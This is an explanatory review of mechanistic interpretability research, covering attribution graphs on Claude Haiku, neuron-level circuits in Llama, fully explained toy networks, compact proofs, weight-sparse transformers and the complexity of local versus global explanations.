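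The researchers grouped and labeled the features before testing the groups. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

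This swap is the best evidence for the two-step route, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento. However, the diagram omits a late feature in the full graph that makes "Austin" less likely in contexts where it is the probable next word, much as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure what such features do but suspect they regulate confidence. The labels are also approximate, and one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas.

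Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. The interventions hold MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Only later effects and changes in the model's answer can differ from what the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues usually picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms.

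### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective judgement, and the published cases come from the successful quarter. When the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting validation. At that rate, 1,000 successful graphs would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read.

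The success rate also varies within a single type of task. Asked for a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Injecting a different planned word in 25 other poems made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* summarises the finding as Claude first picking the final word and then working out a sentence that leads to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the features for the planned words.

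Other researchers can now use the open-source library *circuit-tracer* to build such graphs for models that already have a trained transcoder. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### Why many graphs do not make an account of the model

An attribution graph covers every layer and token position, but it is a local explanation because it holds for only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs. Collecting more graphs doesn't produce a global explanation, even if each one is correct.

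Attention patterns and error nodes differ between prompts. An edge that runs through an attention head can be strong on one prompt and absent on another, and an analyst can't predict which from the graph. How features should be grouped also depends on the prompt. An analyst can group three "digital" features when only the first letter matters, but might have to separate them to explain a different sentence.

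The same behaviour can also involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during", and larger dictionaries produced more specialised features. This makes it hard to tell whether two graphs with no features in common show two mechanisms or the same one.

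Pruning can hide features that prompts share. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the researchers identified 27 features in the groups that seemed to be independent of language. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs, so comparing only the pruned graphs would have shown half as much overlap.

On the other hand, some features clearly recur. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements where the next number should end in 5, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can work out the year from the volume number. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995. Replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9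 changed the predicted year to 1998. Lindsey and colleagues treat the shared features they find as a lower bound on how far mechanisms generalise, since different features may serve the same mechanism.

### Global weights and interference

The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so they could in principle provide the global picture. For a feature s and a later feature t, Ameisen and colleagues add up the decoder vectors that s writes to the layers before t and take the dot product with the encoder vector of t:

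V(s,t) = (Σ D_s) · E_t.

This "virtual weight" measures how strongly s drives t through the residual stream in any context where s is active.

The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. The weight between such a pair can be large and still have no effect on what the model does. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. The researchers also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that were never active on the same token.

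To filter out these connections, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active s is when t is active:

TWERA(s,t) = V(s,t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where E here means the average over a body of text. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. A virtual weight of 10 between features that are never active together gets a score of 0. A weight of 0.1 gets a score of 5 if s has an average activation of 50 when t is active.

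The corrected list for the games feature was much more readable. The drawback, as the example shows, is that co-activation can matter more than the weight itself. The correction also hides inhibition. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, and the score is zero however important the connection is. Effects that pass through attention heads are missing altogether, since they depend on where the heads attend.

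Global weights worked better in a small domain. The researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8.

The intermediate step is necessary because a feature's input f is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. It follows that

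f(1+4) + f(2+3) = f(1+3) + f(2+4).

A feature that is active on both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs lookup features for particular pairs of digits. For addition, the researchers could plot each feature's response to every possible input, which is impossible for ordinary text.

Lindsey and colleagues also had some success with refusals. They followed TWERA scores back from a general "harmful request" feature to features for specific kinds of harm, and forward to features that lead to a refusal. Attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts gave this some support, since several dozen features were consistently influential and had strong global connections to each other. Outside such cases, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand. They say their ultimate goal is units and connections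 that can be interpreted in every context, and that their graphs fall short of it.

### Where the transcoder and the frozen attention mislead

The transcoder is also learned, and it can make errors that don't show in a tidy graph. The simplest is a missing feature. In one test, the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware that searches for passwords, obfuscated with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes at the obfuscated tokens were error nodes. These have no inputs and no interpretation, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Auditors may well care most about unusual inputs like this one, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is least reliable on them.

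Because attention is frozen, a graph also omits why a head attends where it does, though it includes the information the head moves between tokens. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, that a head attends to that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because of a feature marking B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The indirect-object circuit would pose the same problem, since its S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

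Inactive features can also matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. Haiku's answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays depends partly on this suppression, but an ordinary graph misses it because it shows only active features. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

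The hardest errors to notice are mechanisms that exist in the replacement model but not in the original. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 copies what the MLP in layer 2 wrote. A cross-layer transcoder can predict both outputs perfectly with a single layer 2 feature that writes to both layers, so it matches the original on every normal input. But if something erases the output of layer 2, the original's layer 3 has nothing to copy, while the transcoder's feature still writes its usual value there. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible real case in the Copenhagen example, where per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. This interaction disappeared in the cross-layer version.

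To measure the problem, the researchers made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the repaired substitute, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. In a more favourable test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. This result supports using graphs to choose experiments, but long chains of features need their own tests.

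The feature labels can also be wrong. When the researchers labelled the addition features from ordinary text, they labelled the feature for 6 plus 9 as one for sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature's response to every sum, but there is no equivalent check for a feature labelled "harmful request".

For these reasons, the method could easily miss a problem in a model, so Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding none would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

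### Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons

One way to avoid the errors caused by the learned dictionary is to do without it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. An MLP computes a long list of neuron activations, then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders used this output vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, circuits built from the activations before mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output vector.

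The remaining gap closed when they changed how they score neurons. Their method, RelP, treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's non-linear function as constants for a given input. It then multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output in this linearised model. RelP needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients they compared it with needs ten.

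The researchers tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have" and not "has". Keeping about 200 neurons and setting the others to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. These tests used the original model, with attention working normally. The result shows that few MLP neurons matter for this task, but it doesn't explain what attention contributes.

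Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama. The tracing selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups much like those in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". On most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

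Finding a similar route in another model with another unit of analysis makes it less likely that the route is an artifact of the transcoder. The close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and excluded over 90 per cent of the selected neurons. Language models also generated the descriptions, so the interpretation still depended on a learned tool. Like the transcoder method, RelP freezes attention, so its graphs share that limitation.

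The method removes error nodes and the need to train a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model similar in size to Llama 3.1 8B, would take about 3,844 hours on one H100 GPU.

Whether neurons are as good as transcoder features remains open. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but their baseline set every neuron below a chosen activation to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the proper comparison would replace the features with neurons and keep the rest of the tracing method the same. But they mainly compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders. The two teams also measured different things. A circuit of 200 neurons can be small and faithful even if many of its neurons are hard to interpret, and Arora and colleagues concede that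 a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

### Agents that explain circuits

Both methods leave much of the labelling, grouping and testing to people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates part of this work for circuits researchers have already found. For each component, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 looks at experimental results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses further experiments. It can inspect attention patterns, patch activations and convert intermediate states into predicted tokens. Once every component has a role, another call to the model groups the components by function.

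The researchers tested the system on six published analyses. Two covered indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the largest covered 64 attention heads in LLaMA-7B. A second language model, GPT-5, judged the results by matching each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often agreed with the human ones, though seldom perfectly. Letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent gain over a simpler system that wrote its explanations in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results, which did about as well.

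The agreement is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Some matches are easy because the judge chooses among a few descriptions. The GPT-2 circuit for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" has only two groups of components, so random matching would be right about half the time.

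A disagreement with earlier work doesn't necessarily mean the agent is wrong. Earlier researchers described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. In the LLaMA circuit, several heads in a large group did not consistently behave as the original paper described. Like the name movers, these cases cast doubt on labels based on one set of prompts.

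Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no human explanation as a reference. It checks whether components with the same described role are functionally interchangeable, which roughly means that they can stand in for each other. They present it as a first step that doesn't solve every problem they found. Interchangeability alone would not prove a description correct, because two heads can do the same job and share the same wrong label.

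## Small networks explained in full

The indirect-object circuit covers one family of prompts, and an attribution graph covers a single prompt. When a network is small and performs only one task, researchers can try to explain what every part does on every possible input. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came close to this for a transformer that does addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

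### Addition as rotation

The network converts each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding (the vector for that token) holds the angle's cosine and sine. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

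Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc),

which is largest when c is the right answer.

The same method works on a clock face, with 12 numbers instead of 113. With k = 1, each number is a step of 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2, which is the remainder when 8 + 6 = 14 is divided by 12.

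The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, so a small error could change the result. With a second frequency, k = 5, each step from one number to the next is 150°. Adding the two scores gives the right answer a total of 2, its neighbours 0, and the best wrong answers 1. With 113 numbers and one frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

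### How complete the account is

The weights fit this description closely. The embeddings contain only six of the 56 possible frequencies to a significant degree, and later parts of the network use five of those six. The map from MLP neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also found that 433 of the 512 neurons approximately compute a quadratic function of the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

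They then tested the account with ablations, measuring the effect on the loss, the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers that training is meant to reduce. The loss rose considerably when they removed any of the five frequencies from the logits, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five. When they erased the ten wave directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

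The account does not describe the network completely. Removing everything it leaves out improves the network slightly, and the cosine formula explains only 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. But the account does explain why the network gets the right answer on every input.

The analysis also explained a delay known as grokking. Networks like this one first memorise their training examples and start to answer new ones correctly only much later, after around 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers tracked the loss with only the five frequencies kept and found that the trigonometric mechanism had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. They say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

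### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some of them use a different algorithm. They call the one above the Clock. The other, the Pizza, also places numbers on a circle, but it then averages the two vectors. The midpoint is

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)),

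where E_a and E_b are the two embeddings. The line through the centre on which this point lies depends only on the sum, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the point. On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of two opposite numbers, such as 8 and 2, is the centre of the circle, which belongs to no slice. This shows up in the logits:

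Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite points. To test for it, Zhong and colleagues took a network whose attention was fixed to treat all tokens equally and kept only one of its circles. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because each circle works well for some pairs that the others handle badly.

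Which algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. The Clock must multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. When the researchers gradually restored normal attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp threshold. Both kinds of network reached 100 per cent accuracy, so an analyst could not tell from the answers alone which algorithm a network used.

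Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Many of these networks had artificially weakened attention, so the figures don't measure how common circles are in ordinary training. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly the same structure in networks with other depths and primes. Still, an account that covers every input of one network may not hold for another network with the same task and accuracy.

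### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by whether it helps to prove something about the network. The theorem they aim for is

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that calculates a number b from the network's weights. The second is a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The theorem therefore holds even if the network uses an unexpected algorithm, though b may then be very low. A good explanation should give a short proof, in which the program needs few operations, and a tight bound, with b close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* uses the proof's length to test the explanation's simplicity and the bound's tightness to test its accuracy.

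Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The researchers used this mechanism to different degrees in different proofs.

- **Brute force** ignores the mechanism and runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million.
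- **The cubic proof** treats the head's attention, its copying and the direct path around it separately. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the mixtures of them. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.
- **Sub-cubic proofs** also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to. They replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume that whatever remains takes the values that do the most damage.

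| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, and its lower bound on accuracy is less than five percentage points below the brute-force figure. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 points. Even the cubic bound is loose, since it allows for errors on nearly 790,000 sequences when the network makes about 13,000. It also doesn't identify the inputs on which the network is wrong.

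The third and fourth rows differ by one trick. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x,y) + g(y,z) but can only afford to vary two quantities at a time. Minimising f and g separately is valid but pessimistic, because y may take one value in f and another in g. If ḡ(y) is the average of g over z, a better bound is often

min [f(x,y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y,z) − ḡ(y)].

This works when g depends mostly on y, and the researchers knew where to use it because they understood which parts of the network barely vary. They also found that the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern the proofs assumed. This suggests that a bound's tightness can measure how faithful an explanation is.

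### How small errors accumulate

The head's attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. The product is extremely simple, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. But computing the full product is expensive, so a short proof would approximate each matrix separately. If A and B are two of the matrices, with simple parts A₀ and B₀ and small errors δA and δB, then

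AB = A₀B₀ + A₀δB + δA B₀ + δA δB.

Suppose the simple parts have size 100 and the errors have size 1. The last three terms can then add up to 100 + 100 + 1 = 201. In a trained network the errors usually don't line up with the large parts, so the real total may be far smaller. But unless the researchers can explain why, the proof has to allow for 201, and every further matrix makes the problem worse.

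When Gross and colleagues tried this, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting accuracy guarantee was worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would be much worse in a network with dozens of layers. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees.

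### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, studies estimates of this kind. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of simple tasks. ARC defines an explanation as a calculation of a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples, and judges the result by two standards.

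The more practical standard requires the calculation to be at least as accurate as random sampling (running the network on random inputs) for the same amount of computing. The stricter standard, which ARC calls surprise accounting, measures in bits the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

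ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a sequence and report the position of the second-largest number. At each step, such a network updates its hidden state h with the next input x:

h_new = ReLU(W h + u x),

where W and u are weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last input, another set of weights converts h into one logit per position.

| Parameters | Sequence length | Accuracy | What ARC has achieved |
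|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling; "more-or-less" full understanding |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial description; no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest of these networks approximates a perfect version that ARC built by hand. In that version, the two neurons end with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ and x₁ are the first and second inputs. For the inputs 3 and 5, the state is first (3, 0) and then (2, 0). The logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In the trained network, the weights that should balance exactly are off by about one part in 2,000. ARC calculated from this that the trained network should make an error on about one in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. The explanation used about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks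 plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that produced the network.

ARC reached this result by checking each region of inputs on which the network is linear. This network has only six regions, but the number grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. For the 432-parameter network, it identified what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One of them tracks the largest input so far, excluding the most recent one. These findings helped ARC build a 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99 per cent accuracy. Most of the trained network's neurons, however, have no known counterpart in the hand-built one.

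ARC says that matching random sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough. It also argues that, because large language models can easily do these networks' tasks, anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to understand the networks.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The modular addition network has more than 200,000, judging by the sizes of its weight matrices, but they follow a regular pattern that people can recognise. ARC's standard is also stricter. Descriptions of five neurons may help someone predict mistakes even if they don't produce an accuracy figure. Estimating average accuracy by random sampling takes little compute. Calculating from the weights would help most with rare failures, since finding a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs takes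 about a billion samples.

### Training networks to be easier to explain

Researchers can also change the training so that the network is easier to analyse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

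To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Each connection in these circuits is a single non-zero weight, so the circuits are much more detailed than those made of whole attention heads. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

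One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP produces one signal that indicates the opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, but its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may do more on other text than this circuit shows.

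Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, which predicted an error on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. They explained three circuits in this way, all chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's time.

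### Are the small circuits faithful?

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although the advantage was less clear on one of the three tasks. But the search also found a circuit for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. That circuit needed about 30 nodes to exceed 95 per cent accuracy, compared with around 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

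In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, so these circuits did the original task in a different way from the model.

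These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, and Drori suspects that using averages would have produced larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also confirmed that removing their circuits from the full model badly damaged its performance, and tested their interpretations by patching. They agree that stricter tests of faithfulness are necessary.

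*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) analyzes single weights instead of searching for circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. However, explaining weights one by one does not show how they work together.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

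Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model sparser makes its circuits easier to interpret but reduces its ability. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to explain such models fully with this method.

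They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using learned maps called bridges to translate the activations of one into those of the other. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The probability that the dense model would close the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

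Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers. They show that the bridge can find a signal that influences the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes the signal with the same circuit as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that may recur in larger dense models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would take less compute but would not cover the whole model.

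## The computational cost of local and global explanations

In the cases so far, global explanations, which cover more inputs, have taken more work than local ones. A trained person can read one attribution graph in an hour or two, but ARC still has no full explanation of a network with 432 parameters. Complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, gives a way to test whether this pattern holds more generally. It roughly holds for circuits, but it sometimes fails for explanations in terms of input features.

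### Classes of difficulty

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to 100. Anyone given the right selection can confirm it by adding, but finding it may mean trying a large share of the 2ⁿ possible selections from a list of n numbers.

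For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. For example, one counterexample proves that a network does not give the same answer on every input. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy includes questions that combine "there exists" with "for every", such as whether some choice works against every possible response. Even checking one candidate choice can be a coNP problem.

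A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, but most researchers believe they do and that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

### Sufficient sets of input features

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, used these classes to compare explanations that consist of input features. An input feature is one entry of the input, such as a pixel or an answer on a form, and not a feature in a network's activations. They consider a model f with n yes-or-no input features and a yes-or-no output. A set of features S is a local sufficient reason for an input x if

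f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z,

where (x_S; z_rest) takes the features in S from x and the others from z. Fixing the features in S therefore settles the prediction, whatever the other features are. S is a global sufficient reason if it does this for every input:

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every x and every z.

Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants who have debts and no guarantor, and approves everyone else. It also receives, but ignores, whether the person applied online. For an applicant with a guarantor and no debts, either fact is a local sufficient reason on its own. The only global sufficient reason that leaves out the online feature is {debts, guarantor}, because each of these features matters for some applicant.

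Researchers usually prefer smaller sets because they are easier to understand. The table shows how hard it is to check whether a given set is sufficient and to find a smallest one.

| Model | Task | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Check a set | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Linear model | Find a smallest set | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | Check a set | Polynomial | Polynomial |
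| Decision tree | Find a smallest set | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Neural network | Check a set | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Neural network | Find a smallest set | Complete for the second level | coNP-complete |

The usual belief is right about linear models. For example, suppose a model outputs yes when 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6, and all four features of an input are 1. The analyst knows exactly what each feature contributes, so they can explain the output by selecting features, largest contribution first, until the rest cannot change it. Here a and b contribute 8, so the output is yes whatever c and d are.

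To explain the model's behavior on all inputs, the analyst has to find out whether d ever changes the answer. It does so only when the other terms add up to exactly 5, as when a is 1 and b and c are 0. With many weights, this becomes the problem of finding numbers on a list that add up to a target.

For decision trees and neural networks, finding a smallest set is harder for one input than for all inputs. A linear model is a neural network without hidden layers, so the table also shows that adding hidden layers makes both tasks harder for one input but does not change their complexity class for all inputs.

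### Why all inputs can be easier than one

A search for a smallest local sufficient set may have to consider many candidates. Suppose a model answers yes when at least 10 of its 20 features are 1, and the input is all ones. Any 10 features then form a smallest sufficient set, so there are 184,756 of them. In a decision tree, each candidate is easy to check, but the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of features. In a neural network, checking each candidate is also coNP-complete, which moves the search to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

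By contrast, there is only one minimal global set. If a model depends on a feature, then for some input, changing that feature alone changes the prediction. A set that omits the feature isn't sufficient for that input, so every global sufficient set must include it. Together, the features the model depends on are also sufficient, so they make up the minimal global set. In the 20-feature example, this set contains all 20 features.

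An analyst can find this set by going through the features in any order and dropping each unnecessary one. For a decision tree, each check compares pairs of leaves, the end points that contain the tree's answers, and takes polynomial time. For a neural network, the analyst needs about n calls to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given range.

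The same procedure works for one input, but it only finds a set from which no feature can be dropped, and this set may be much larger than the smallest one. The reversal therefore applies to finding the smallest explanation. Finding any set without superfluous features takes n checks for both local and global explanations.

Bassan and colleagues also describe a link between local and global explanations. They call a set of features a contrastive reason for an input if changing features in the set can change the prediction. A global sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive reason of every input, because otherwise the prediction could change while the sufficient set stayed fixed.

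In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. No feature is in all three, but {2,4} shares a feature with each, so the smallest set that does this has two features. {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} also work for these three reasons. The full list of contrastive reasons for a real model would determine which of these to use. If changing features 1 and 2 together can change the prediction, changing them one at a time must flip it at one of the two steps. So {1} or {2} is a contrastive reason on its own for some input, and the global set has to include that feature.

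The global set may be easier to find, but it is often uninformative. In an image classifier, nearly every pixel probably affects the output for at least one possible image, so the global set could be the entire image. The set also doesn't show how the model combines the features.

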